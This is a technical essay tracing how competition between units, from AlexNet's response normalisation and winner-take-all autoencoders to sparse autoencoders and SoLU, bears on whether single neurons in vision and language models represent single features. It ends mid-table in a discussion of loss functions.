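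AlexNet's first layer learned oriented edges and coloured blobs. Krizhevsky and colleagues reported that response normalisation cut the network's top-5 error by 1.2 percentage points. Top-5 error is the share of images whose correct label is not among the network's five best guesses. In 2014 Karen Simonyan and Andrew Zisserman tried response normalisation in their deeper VGG network and got a top-5 error of 10.5 per cent with it and 10.4 per cent without. It also used more memory and time, so they left it out. Most later vision networks used batch normalisation instead, which rescales each unit by its own statistics and involves no competition between units. Networks without response normalisation still learn edges in their first layer, so the inhibition it provides wasn't the cause of AlexNet's edges. Competition within a layer returned in 2022 with SoLU, an activation function for language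 models.

Srivastava, Masci and colleagues used competition as a network's only nonlinearity in *Compete to Compute* (2013). They divided each layer into blocks of two units. In each block, the unit with the larger weighted sum outputs that sum and the other outputs zero, so 0.8 and 0.5 become 0.8 and 0. Training changes only the winners' weights. With three layers of 500 blocks, the network misclassified 1.28 per cent of handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, about the same as a rectified network trained with dropout (random silencing of units).

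Competition helped more with memory. Srivastava and colleagues trained networks on the digits 0 to 4, then on 5 to 9, and tested them again on 0 to 4. The error was 6.1 per cent with blocks of competing units, 16.6 per cent with rectified units and 57.8 per cent with sigmoid units, which respond along a smooth curve. Each digit had its own typical set of winners. Similar digits such as 3 and 8 shared more winners than 1 and 2 did, and training greatly reduced the overlap between the sets for different digits.

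In a follow-up, *Understanding Locally Competitive Networks*, Srivastava, Masci and colleagues (2014) tested how much the set of active units reveals about an image. They recorded which units were active for each digit, but not how strongly, and classified each of 10,000 test digits by finding the training digits with the most similar records. This method made 154 errors, against 142 for the network's own output. The gap was larger on photographs of 100 kinds of object, where the method's error rate was 43.6 per cent, against 34.5 per cent for the network's output.

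The results concern sets of units and provide little evidence about single units. One unit in each block of two wins for any given image, so half the layer is always active, which is a dense code in Foldiak and Endres's terms. An average unit wins for half of all images and so belongs to the sets for several digits. Competition within these blocks therefore produces a useful division of labour, but it does not make the code sparse or give each unit its own feature.

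### Fewer active units, larger features

A stricter rule keeps only a few units in the entire layer. Makhzani and Frey (2013), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, applied it to an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input from the activity of a hidden layer. For an input x, the network

1. computes z = Wᵀx + b, a weighted sum for every hidden unit;
2. keeps the k largest values and sets the others to zero;
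3. reconstructs the input as Wz + b′ and changes the weights of the k active units to reduce the squared error.

This is the top-k form of winner-take-all competition. Makhzani and Frey objected to penalties like that of Lee and colleagues because a low average activity for each unit does not guarantee a sparse code for each image. Top-k does guarantee it, but a simple image gets as many active units as a complicated one, which was Spratling and Johnson's complaint about such rules.

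When 1,000 units were trained on handwritten digits, their features grew larger as k fell. At k = 100 the features were small local fragments, at k = 40 they were longer strokes, and at k = 10 they were too global to divide a digit into parts. A simple classifier trained on these features had an error of 1.54 per cent at k = 40, 1.35 per cent at k = 25 and 2.10 per cent at k = 10. Trained on patches of photographs with k = 50, the units learned small striped features like those of Olshausen and Field.

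The features grow because fewer active units have to reproduce the same image. If a digit has 100 dark pixels, a hundred active units can reproduce it with one pixel each, but ten units have to cover ten pixels each, and a single unit needs a pattern for the whole digit. With only one active unit, the layer is close to K-means clustering. Makhzani and Frey saw the beginnings of this at k = 15, where a few units each captured a group of images early in training and many of the rest became dead units. They avoided it by starting at k = 100 and lowering k gradually.

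The experiment contradicts a simple version of the expectation about sparseness, because the sparsest code had the least reusable features even though the images and the number of units stayed the same. As in Seung's later network, the designer's choice of setting determined whether a unit learned a part or a whole.

Top-k also differs from the inhibition in sparse coding, because it compares the units' drives without considering how much their patterns overlap. In the earlier example of two overlapping edges, top-k with k = 2 would keep both units active for an image of the first edge alone. Makhzani and Frey proved that the k largest drives belong to the right units if

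kμ ≤ z_k / (2z₁),

where μ is the largest overlap between any two patterns of length 1, and z₁ and z_k are the strongest and weakest of the true activities. With 25 active units of equal strength, no overlap may exceed 0.02. That is a demanding condition for a thousand pen strokes that cross the same pixels.

In *Winner-Take-All Autoencoders*, Makhzani and Frey (2014) made images compete for each unit instead of having units compete for each image. If training uses 100 images at a time and the limit is 5 per cent, each unit keeps its five largest activities across the 100 images and the network sets the other 95 to zero. Every unit therefore keeps learning, and a complicated image can have more active units than a simple one. Trained on faces, the units learned mouths, noses, glasses and the borders of the face, with separate units for the same part in different places.

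A convolutional version also kept only the largest activity in each unit's map. Without any such limit, convolutional autoencoders learned filters that copied single pixels, even with dropout. With this limit alone, they learned local filters that contributed to every image. When each unit could also be active for only 20 per cent of images, the features were rarer and more useful for classification. At 5 per cent, the features again became too specialised to serve as parts.

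Other researchers have since reused both rules. *AHA! an 'Artificial Hippocampal Algorithm' for Episodic Machine Learning* (2019) combined top-k competition at each position with a rule that trains every filter on every batch. Training on handwritten characters produced detectors for straight and curved edges. Top-k also became common in sparse autoencoders trained on the activity of language models. *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) describes it as easier to train than the version that uses rectification.

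### Units against random directions

Most image classifiers have no rule that makes the units of a layer compete. Even AlexNet's later layers have rectification but no response normalisation. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, asked whether single units in such layers are more meaningful than arbitrary mixtures of units. If φ(x) is the list of a layer's activities for image x, the activity of unit i is one entry, while a random direction v gives the weighted sum φ(x)·v. They collected the images, from a set not used in training, that gave the highest values for single units and for random directions.

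Szegedy and colleagues compared the images that most strongly activated single units in a digit classifier with those that most strongly activated random directions in the space of unit activities. The images for one unit might share a round stroke at the bottom, and the images for a random direction shared similar features. AlexNet gave similar results with photographs. The researchers concluded that meaning lies in the space of activities as a whole rather than in individual units.

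The observation is sound, but the conclusion depends on looking only at the top images. Unit v₁ in the 45-degree example is most active when both features are present, so its top images all contain both and it looks like a consistent detector of the pair. Only its weaker responses show that it also responds to each feature alone. Szegedy and colleagues also judged the images by eye and did not count how many units or directions had a recognisable meaning.

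In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) counted the units that detect labelled concepts. They assembled images with labels for 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, textures and colours, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each unit they set a threshold that its activity exceeded at only 0.5 per cent of all positions, and marked the regions above it. The score for a concept is the area where the unit's regions overlap the labelled regions, divided by the total area that either covers. A unit counts as a detector of its best concept if the score exceeds 0.04. This cutoff is low enough to include units that respond mostly outside the concept. If a concept covers 1,000 pixels and a unit marks 500, of which 100 fall on the concept, the score is 100/1,400, or 0.07, although four-fifths of the marked area lies elsewhere.

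They then took a version of AlexNet trained to recognise places, applied a random rotation to the 256 units of its last convolutional layer, and scored the rotated units in the same way. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80 per cent. Smaller rotations caused smaller losses. The same low threshold applied before and after rotation, so it can't explain the difference.

The rotation removed no information, because the next layer could undo it. The extended version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), checked this by retraining the later layers of a similar network. Accuracy reached 51.7 per cent with the rotated activities and 51.9 per cent with the originals. Rotation also reduced the number of detectors in two more versions of AlexNet, one trained on places and one on objects. In the same study, one rotated unit appeared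 from its top images to be a consistent head detector, but its score over the whole data set was lower. Judging units by their top images, as Szegedy and colleagues did, can miss this difference.

A random direction's top images can look meaningful, as Szegedy and colleagues found, but the units of this layer match labelled concepts far better than random directions do. Bau and colleagues tested only convolutional layers, and the fully connected layers near AlexNet's output may be different. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) found that units there tend to respond to a variety of concepts, and one seemed to combine a yellow dog and a bathtub.

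A random direction is also a weak baseline. In a layer of 256 units, it typically gives each unit a weight of about 1/16, so it mixes nearly everything the layer represents. A unit that mixed just two features would still score much better. The scoring method keeps only the best label for each unit, so it can miss such mixtures. One unit in GoogLeNet, another classifier of the period, responded to white ellipsoids as well as jets. The rotation experiment is therefore evidence that the layer has a privileged basis, but not that each unit represents a single feature.

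Lateral inhibition is an unlikely cause of the alignment. VGG has no response normalisation, yet it had the highest ratio of distinct detectors to units among the designs the extended study compared. Training affected which features appeared. Networks trained on places had more detectors than those trained on objects, and a network trained to colour black-and-white pictures had almost no colour detectors. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) later found many interpretable units in newer models, trained with and without labels.

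A unit's selectivity does not by itself show how much the network depends on it. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) discusses an earlier finding that removing units selective for one class reduced overall accuracy no more than removing other units.

### Shared axes

Labelled concepts can only reveal axes that people have names for, a limit that comparing two networks avoids. If training leaves the axes arbitrary, two networks might represent the same information but have no units in common. For instance, one could encode two independent features of equal variance with the aligned code and the other with the 45-degree code. They would be identical under a comparison that allows rotation, but the best correlation between a unit in one and a unit in the other would be only 0.71. If units in separately trained networks match better than such a rotation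 would allow, something must favour certain axes.

In a 2024 preprint, Meenakshi Khosla, Alex Williams, Josh McDermott and Nancy Kanwisher looked for privileged representational axes in recordings from several brain systems and in deep networks trained on natural images or sounds. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) report in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* that the axes were consistent between individuals and between networks with different designs and training objectives. Networks also shared axes with brain systems that process the sense they were trained on. The networks had no information about why faces or food matter to people, so biological importance cannot fully explain these axes.

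This is stronger evidence that the axes aren't arbitrary than the rotation of a single AlexNet layer, and it doesn't depend on a list of concepts. But a shared axis can still carry more than one feature, since two networks could both have a unit that responds to horses and dogs. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2025) also found that very different vision networks have much in common, and that fewer than ten shared dimensions of a network preserve most of its similarity to the brain. These dimensions can be combinations of many units, so the result doesn't address which axes the units use.

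Khosla and colleagues also report that the shared axes keep fewer neurons active and reduce the wiring needed downstream. These advantages may explain why the axes arise, though they are not necessarily the cause. In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Sudhanshu Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) tested a possible cause by training 180 networks to classify small photographs while pushing the units of one layer either towards or away from those of a reference network. For every layer tested, the networks pushed towards the reference were more accurate than those pushed away, and the gap was larger in deeper layers.

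They take this as evidence that nonlinear activation functions such as rectification make some axes more useful than others. This is plausible and compatible with the rotated AlexNet result, where the next operation, a weighted sum, could undo the rotation before any nonlinearity applied. But their measure of alignment reflects the whole population as well as single units, so pushing a network away from the reference may have removed useful information as well as changing its axes.

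## Sparse coding applied to trained networks, 2023 to 2026

Neurons in language models often respond to several unrelated features, as some units in vision networks do. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Its single MLP layer had 512 neurons, one of which responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Without changing the model, Bricken's group trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rewrite the activity of all 512 neurons as a sparse code.

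### Why the sparse code moved outside the model

Bricken and colleagues had first tried to make the model itself sparse. In the most extreme attempts, only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition. Single neurons still responded to several features. They explain this with a model that has one neuron, either on or off, and four equally common features, A, B, C and D, each followed by a different word. Language models learn by minimizing cross-entropy, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next word.

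If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's word perfectly and splits its probability evenly among three words the rest of the time. The average loss is ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always splits its probability evenly between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Training therefore favors the polysemantic neuron. With squared error on the predicted probabilities, both solutions would have a loss of 0.5.

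This is direct evidence against the simplest form of the expectation that sparsity puts features in single units, because the neurons were still polysemantic under the strictest possible competition. An SAE is trained with a squared-error loss, so this particular pressure towards mixing doesn't apply to it.

### The 1996 model with a new encoder

Let x be the list of 512 neuron activities for one token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The SAE computes its own activities f and a reconstruction x̂:

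f = ReLU(W_e (x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

ReLU is rectification, and b_d and b_e are learned constants. Each column of W_d is one SAE unit's basis function. Training minimizes the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ.

*Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties* had the same two terms, an error and a cost for activity.

| | 1996 model | 2023 SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 256 pixels | 512 neuron activities |
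| Number of units | 192 | 512 to 131,072 |
| Reconstruction | Weighted sum of basis functions | The same, plus a constant |
| Penalty | log(1 + x²) or similar | Absolute value |
| Activities | Positive or negative | Zero or positive |
| Length of basis functions | Adjusted to equalize variance | Fixed at 1 |
| Finding the activities | Repeated adjustment, with inhibition | One weighted sum per unit, then rectification |

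*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise describes the SAE as classical sparse coding applied to a network's activity instead of images, and it notes the familiar limit that reconstruction can't separate two features that always occur together. Dead units were again a problem, and Bricken's group periodically reset them to respond to inputs that the SAE was reconstructing badly.

Most rows of the table describe minor differences, but the last describes a lack of competition between units. A standard SAE doesn't have the overlap-weighted inhibition of the 1996 model, so no unit's activity affects any other unit's on the same input.

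### What one pass costs

Training can build some of the missing inhibition into the encoder, because W_e is separate from W_d. If two edges overlap, for example, training can adjust the encoder weights so that the second edge's unit doesn't respond to the first edge. This stops working when there are more patterns than dimensions.

Suppose three patterns point 120 degrees apart in a plane, and at most two are present at once. Unit 1 should have an activity of 1 whenever pattern 1 is present at strength 1, whether alone or with pattern 2 or 3. While a rectified unit is active, its activity is a weighted sum plus a constant, so its weights must give zero for both pattern 2 and pattern 3. In a plane, only all-zero weights do that, and a unit with those weights doesn't respond to pattern 1 either. Competing units avoid this problem because only the units active for the current input correct each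 other's activity.

In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove that when inputs can contain two or more features and there are more features than dimensions, an encoder of this type can't recover every sparse code, even if a better method could. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), this shortfall, called the amortisation gap, disappears only if the encoder is expressive enough and trained well enough to return an optimal code for every input.

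Full sparse coding recovered the true activities more than 10 per cent better than a standard SAE, measured by correlation, in artificial data with 16 features, eight dimensions and three active features per input. O'Neill and colleagues then trained three encoders, each with 16,896 units, on activity from GPT-2 Small. They scored a unit by having one copy of a language model describe it and another use the description to predict which texts would activate it.

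| Encoder | Reconstruction error | Active units per token | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 0.061 | 36 | about 0.6 |
| One extra hidden layer | 0.055 | 31 | 0.83 |
| Locally competitive algorithm | 0.070 | about 19 | about 0.6 |

Restoring inhibition helped on artificial data but did not produce more interpretable units in GPT-2. The competitive version used about half as many active units as the others, so its error is hard to compare with theirs, and O'Neill's group suspect that they trained it poorly. The best scores came from an encoder that used more computation but no competition.

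Bricken and colleagues chose a weak, one-pass encoder partly because it scales to billions of examples, and partly because a stronger one might find features in the activity that the model itself can't access. O'Neill and colleagues consider that choice too restrictive, since many layers of computation produce the activity. A strong encoder does seem to need a further check that the model uses the features found.

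Matching pursuit, an older algorithm, restores competition more simply. The unit whose basis function best matches the input becomes active, the encoder subtracts its contribution, and the units compete again for the remainder. Mozer's pools worked similarly in 1990, but matching pursuit uses the same dictionary at every step. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) compared this encoder with four one-pass SAEs on handwritten digits. With 1,000 units and ten steps, it learned pen strokes that looked more precise than the other SAEs'. It also reconstructed the digits better at every sparsity level they tried.

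The patterns in its dictionary were more similar to one another than those in the other dictionaries, but the patterns it chose for any one image were less similar. Inhibition between overlapping units should have this effect. One-pass encoders work best with nearly perpendicular patterns, as Makhzani and Frey's condition for top-k implied. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) found that, in an artificial hierarchy where related concepts overlap, matching pursuit preserved the relations within and between levels, while existing SAEs distorted them.

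The competition is greedy, however. When the input is the sum of two edges of strength 1 with an overlap of 0.8, the first winner has an activity of 1.8 and the second has only 0.36. This may be related to another finding by Costa and colleagues, that the units with the highest average activity resembled whole digits and tended to win early, while units resembling strokes added the details afterwards.

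### Different seeds and dictionary sizes

If a language model's activity determined a unique sparse code, two SAEs trained on it should learn the same units. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on an MLP layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model. Their SAEs had 32,768 units each, were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and differed only in their random starting weights.

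An algorithm paired the units of the two SAEs to make the pairs as similar as possible, once by encoder weights and once by decoder weights. A unit counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity (the overlap after scaling to length 1) of at least 0.7. Only 42 per cent of units were shared. In Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 units per SAE, the figure was 30 per cent. Even among nine SAEs trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35 per cent of an SAE's units had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

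Units shared by both SAEs tended to have better descriptions, but some unshared units were also easy to interpret. One unshared unit responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the unit matched to it in the other SAE responded to something unrelated. Being easy to interpret is therefore poor evidence that a unit belongs to the one correct dictionary.

Earlier studies of GPT-2 had found that dictionaries trained from different seeds shared more than 90 per cent of their units. Those studies used smaller dictionaries and an absolute-value penalty. Paulo and Belrose confirmed that this penalty gives more agreement between seeds than top-k competition, even with the same number of active units. Longer training also increased agreement. They attribute the disagreement between seeds to the many local optima of the training objective.

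Dictionary size also changes the units. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) moved units between SAEs trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries from 768 to 98,304 units. Adding a unit from a larger SAE to a smaller one usually improved reconstruction if the unit resembled nothing in the smaller dictionary, which showed that the smaller SAE had missed something. Of the 1,536 units in one SAE, 657 had no close match in the SAE half its size.

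Larger dictionaries also combine features. With three colours and three shapes, six units can represent every coloured shape with two active at a time. Nine units, one for each combination, need only one active at a time, so the sparseness penalty favours units such as "blue square". Rumelhart and Zipser found the same dependence on the number of units in 1985, when units in pools of two detected single letters and units in pools of four detected whole pairs.

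To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, with 2,304 units, on the 49,152 basis functions of the first. It used about four units for each basis function. A unit for Albert Einstein broke down into units for science, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. In 73 per cent of cases, a language model given descriptions of a unit's parts picked the right unit out of five.

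The second SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the basis functions, so the breakdown is far from complete. The smaller pieces also may not be the true features, since the second SAE's size determined how finely it divided the basis functions. Leask's group conclude only that researchers should choose a dictionary size to suit their task, and they note that they studied two language models and no very large SAEs.

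### The wrong number of active units

The designer also sets how many SAE units are active on average, either directly or through λ. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) showed that too few active units can produce the wrong features. Researchers had commonly treated the choice only as a trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction accuracy.

Suppose that, out of ten inputs, two contain both of two features, one contains only the first, one contains only the second and six contain neither. The features are perpendicular with strength 1, and only one unit can be active per input. A correct dictionary, with one unit for each feature, misses one feature in each of the two inputs that contain both, for a total squared error of 2. If the units instead represent the mixtures (0.85, 0.53) and (0.53, 0.85), the total error falls to about 0.76. Minimizing reconstruction error therefore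 favors the wrong dictionary, because a single unit has to represent both features when they occur together.

In their first test, five features were each present in 40 per cent of inputs, and one of them was positively correlated with the other four. An SAE with an average of two active units, matching the average number of features per input, learned all five. They started another SAE from the correct solution but with an average of 1.8 active units, and training mixed the correlated feature into the units for the other four. When they made the correlations negative, training mixed a negative amount of that feature into those units.

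A larger test had 50 features, 11 of them active on average. With a limit of five active units, the trained SAE had an error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary. Starting with too many active units and lowering the number to 11 still led to the right features. Makhzani and Frey had similarly lowered k gradually to avoid dead units. When training started with too few active units, many units remained mixed even after the number was raised to 11.

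No one knows how many SAE units should be active at once for a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate the number from how similar the basis functions are to one another, since basis functions that mix features are more alike. In Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b the estimate was around 200, and single concepts were also easiest to predict from a few SAE units at about that value. Many publicly available SAEs use fewer than 100. They acknowledge that the measure is better at ruling out low values than at finding an exact optimum, because some of its curves are nearly flat over a wide range.

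### Random baselines

An SAE with the correct number of active units can still fail to recover the features when many of them share few dimensions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated artificial activity from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, and gave four kinds of SAE the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When all features were equally common, top-k recovered 99.9 per cent of them, while the other three recovered almost none but explained about 67 per cent of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, top-k recovered 43 per cent and the others 7 to 9 per cent, mainly the most common ones.

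Top-k's success shows that the features could be recovered in the easy case, and that strictly limiting the number of active units for each input can help. But Paulo and Belrose found that top-k was less stable on real models. These results are hard to reconcile unless real activity lacks the independent, equally common features of the artificial data.

For real activity, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with versions in which they fixed part of the network at random values. In a frozen decoder, the basis functions never change. In a soft-frozen decoder, each basis function must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. In a frozen encoder, the directions that activate the units never change. The results below are for Gemma-2-2B. The concept test predicts a labelled concept from a single SAE unit.

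| | Variance explained | Concept test |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.60 | 0.65 |

Random guessing would score 0.50 on the concept test. With more than 70,000 units to choose from, some will match a concept by chance, so the test is weak evidence of what was learned in training. Olshausen and Field's 1996 work supports a similar point, because the activities of its random basis functions were already quite sparse.

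The soft-frozen version explained 0.79 of the variance, and its units scored 0.88 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. But it is a weak test of randomness, because a basis function with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a component of 0.6 along a learned one. Two random directions in this layer's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. The fully frozen versions are fairer baselines, and they reconstructed the activity much less well. Korznikov's group present the study as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

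### Detectors outside the model

Even an SAE that passed all these tests would not show that the model's own neurons are aligned with features. Let R rotate the 512 neuron activities, so that x becomes Rx. If W_e becomes W_eRᵀ, W_d becomes RW_d and b_d becomes Rb_d, the SAE's activities f stay the same, and so does the loss. The training objective therefore can't be used to tell a model with one feature per neuron from a model that spreads every feature over all its neurons. Features can lie along the SAE's own units because its penalty applies to each unit separately.

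Finding out whether a feature also has its own neuron requires looking at the neurons, as Bricken and colleagues did for an SAE unit that responds to Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens that activated the unit, and 98 per cent of those that activated it strongly. Removing the unit's contribution made the model worse at predicting Arabic text.

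The unit's basis function had weights of magnitude at least 0.1 on 27 neurons, and the three largest in magnitude were negative. The neuron whose activity followed the unit most closely responded to a mixture of non-English languages, with Arabic only a small part. When they trained a second transformer from a different seed, its SAE had a very similar Arabic unit (correlation 0.91). They chose this feature partly because it was easy to test, and they acknowledge that other features may have their own neurons.

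## Language models trained with competing units, 2022 to 2026

An SAE leaves the language model unchanged. The alternative is to build competition into the model, so that training favors giving each feature its own neuron. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic tried this in 2022. A few months later, they used very small networks to work out why neurons combine features.

### Why rare features share units

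Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained networks to squeeze a list of features x through a smaller hidden layer and recover it:

h = Wx and x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Each feature was zero with probability S and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimized the squared error of each feature, weighted by an importance the experimenters chose. With five features that were always present and two hidden units, the network represented the two most important features in perpendicular directions and did not represent the other three. When five equally important features were each present in 5 per cent of inputs, the network represented all five, in directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

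Suppose a network has one hidden unit for two features, each of which is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The network can use the unit only for feature 1 and always predict p for feature 2, which gives an average squared error of p(1 − p). Or it can set the unit to h = x₁ − x₂, reading feature 1 from positive values and feature 2 from negative ones. Errors then occur only when both features are present and cancel out, so the average squared error is 2p².

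| p | Error with a reserved unit | Error with a shared unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0002 |

Sharing becomes better once p falls below a third. Elhage and colleagues found a similarly abrupt switch in trained networks and compared it to a phase change in physics.

Olshausen and Field's algorithm also relied on rare features, but it penalised active units, so a code that mixed two features incurred a larger penalty than one that kept them apart. The toy networks have no such penalty, and because rare features seldom occur together, overlapping them adds little error. The rarity that lets sparse coding recover features therefore makes a small layer more likely to overlap them.

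The hidden layer in these experiments has no privileged basis, because rotating W leaves WᵀW unchanged. Elhage and colleagues therefore applied a ReLU to the hidden layer too, to study single neurons. With ten features and five neurons, many neurons represented exactly one feature. As the features became rarer, more neurons became polysemantic, and the same network could contain both kinds.

That network gained nothing from its hidden rectification, since its only task was to copy the input. Given a bias, it would have raised every neuron into the range where rectification has no effect. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained another network to output the absolute value of each feature, which does require rectification:

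|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

If features don't share neurons, each feature needs two, so 40 neurons have room for only 20 of the 100 features. When the features were dense, each neuron represented one feature. When they were sparse enough, features shared neurons, and the neurons still computed useful approximations. At intermediate sparsity, the neurons for the most important features tended to represent only one feature each, while many others had a large weight on one feature and smaller weights on others.

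An absolute-value penalty on the hidden activities removed superposition from the toy networks, but it increased their error. Elhage and colleagues interpret the penalty as eliminating features below a certain importance. So a sparseness penalty can produce one feature per neuron by making the network drop the features that have no neuron of their own. Losing those features would substantially worsen a language model, which has to represent many people and things that each occur in fewer than one token in a million.

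The toy experiments also assume that a feature is a single direction. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that some interpretable features have a more complicated geometry. For these features, "one feature per neuron" may not be possible.

### Softmax as lateral inhibition

In each layer of a transformer, an MLP block takes weighted sums of its input, applies a nonlinear function and passes on weighted sums of the results. The neurons are the values just after the nonlinear function. Many language models used a function called GeLU, which is close to x × sigmoid(1.7x) and treats every neuron separately. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the sigmoid with a softmax, in which all the neurons share a denominator:

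SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ exp(xᵢ) / Σ exp(xⱼ), with the sum over all neurons j.

They chose this function partly because it acts as lateral inhibition. A strongly driven neuron increases the denominator and so suppresses the others. The function also shrinks a pattern that is spread over several neurons more than an equally long one that lies along a single neuron:

| Input, always of length 4 | Output | Length of output |
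|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 3.79, 0, 0, 0 | 3.79 |
| 2.83, 2.83, 0, 0 | 1.34, 1.34, 0, 0 | 1.89 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 |

Rectification would leave all three inputs unchanged, and AlexNet's response normalisation would shrink them equally if its sum covered all units. SoLU therefore favours representing features in single neurons much more strongly.

SoLU alone made models perform like ordinary models 30 to 50 per cent smaller. Elhage and colleagues then added LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the activities and divides by their standard deviation. With LayerNorm, SoLU models of up to 50 billion parameters performed about as well as ordinary models of the same size.

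LayerNorm can also restore what SoLU has suppressed, because it removes the overall scale of its input. It turns both (2, 2, 0, 0) and (0.02, 0.02, 0, 0) into (1, 1, −1, −1). A feature spread over many neurons can therefore be shrunk by SoLU and regain its full size afterwards, as long as no strong single-neuron feature is also present.

LayerNorm cancels any factor common to all the neurons, so the softmax denominator has no effect on the rest of the model. This weakens the case that inhibition is responsible for the results. Elhage and colleagues point out that a model that applied x exp(x) to each neuron separately, followed by LayerNorm, would behave identically. This function is very steep, turning drives of 4 and 1 into activities in a ratio of about 80 to 1. Perhaps this steepness favours single neurons, much as nonlinear Hebbian rules favoured single sources without any competition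 between units.

### Interpretable at first glance

To measure the effect, evaluators judged 60 neurons from each SoLU model and 60 from each ordinary model. They spent one or two minutes on each neuron, reading about 20 passages that strongly activated it. They called a neuron interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80 per cent of its strongest activations. The evaluators were some of the paper's authors, but they did not know which model a neuron came from.

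| Number of layers | Ordinary model | SoLU model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 (four sizes) | about 35% | about 60% |
| 64 | 33% | 42% |

The improvement in the smaller models is too large and consistent to be chance. In the 64-layer model, the improvement is only about five neurons out of 60, which could easily be chance. Elhage and colleagues do not know why the benefit shrank. They suggest, as one possibility, that larger models represent more sophisticated concepts, which a reader can't recognise in two minutes.

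"Softmax Linear Units" also reports a 16-layer model trained with the extra LayerNorm but without SoLU. Its share of interpretable neurons was about halfway between those of the baseline and the SoLU model, so the activation function accounts for only part of the gain at that size.

Some features were quite specific. Three neurons responded to the word "die", one in German, one in Dutch and one in Afrikaans, and another neuron responded to numbers only when they counted people. A small model had a single neuron for hexadecimal text, while a larger one had several, each for a particular hexadecimal character. As with Rumelhart and Zipser's letter pairs, the number of units affected how finely they divided the input.

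One of the researchers studied a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right", sorting about a thousand examples at different activation levels before and after LayerNorm. Unrelated text was much more common among the weak activations after LayerNorm. The test was informal and he knew which examples were which, but the result is what we would expect if features spread across neurons were passing through as small activations.

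Elhage and colleagues later warned that they had become more pessimistic about judging neurons by their strongest activations. Suppose a neuron has an activity of 4 for one feature and 1 for each of ten others, and all eleven are equally common. The 20 strongest examples would all contain the first feature, although the other ten account for ten-elevenths of the neuron's activations. The absolute-value networks contained neurons of this kind. The problem is worse for a design like SoLU, which favours neurons that respond to one feature when highly active but does not require this at lower levels. The figures of 35 and 60 per cent are therefore evidence about strong activations, and the share of neurons with only one feature could be much lower.

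### Losses that favour shared neurons

Stronger competition didn't remove polysemantic neurons either. Bricken and colleagues still found them when only one neuron could be active at a time. Their counterexample showed that cross-entropy loss can be lower when a single neuron fires for two features than when it fires for one.

The same calculation works for a whole layer. Suppose the features never occur together and each is followed by a different word. If a neuron stands for n equally common features, the best prediction when it fires is a probability of 1/n for each of their words. The cross-entropy is then ln n, and the squared error of the predicted probabilities is

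(1 − 1/n)² + (n − 1)/n² = 1 − 1/n.

With eight features and four neurons, exactly one of them active at a time, two of the possible arrangements are:

| Features assigned to the four neurons | Cross-entropy | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| 1, 1, 1, 5 | 1.01 | 0.5 |

Cross-entropy is clearly lower for four polysemantic neurons than for three pure ones and a neuron for everything else, while the squared error is the same for both. In general, K neurons and N equally common features give a squared error of 1 − K/N, no matter how the features are divided among the neurons.

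Bricken and colleagues also suggested that squared error can actively favour pure neurons when some features matter more than others. This is correct in at least some cases. If one on-off neuron has to deal with four features that occur in 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of inputs, the two losses favour different solutions:

| The neuron fires for | Cross-entropy | Squared error |
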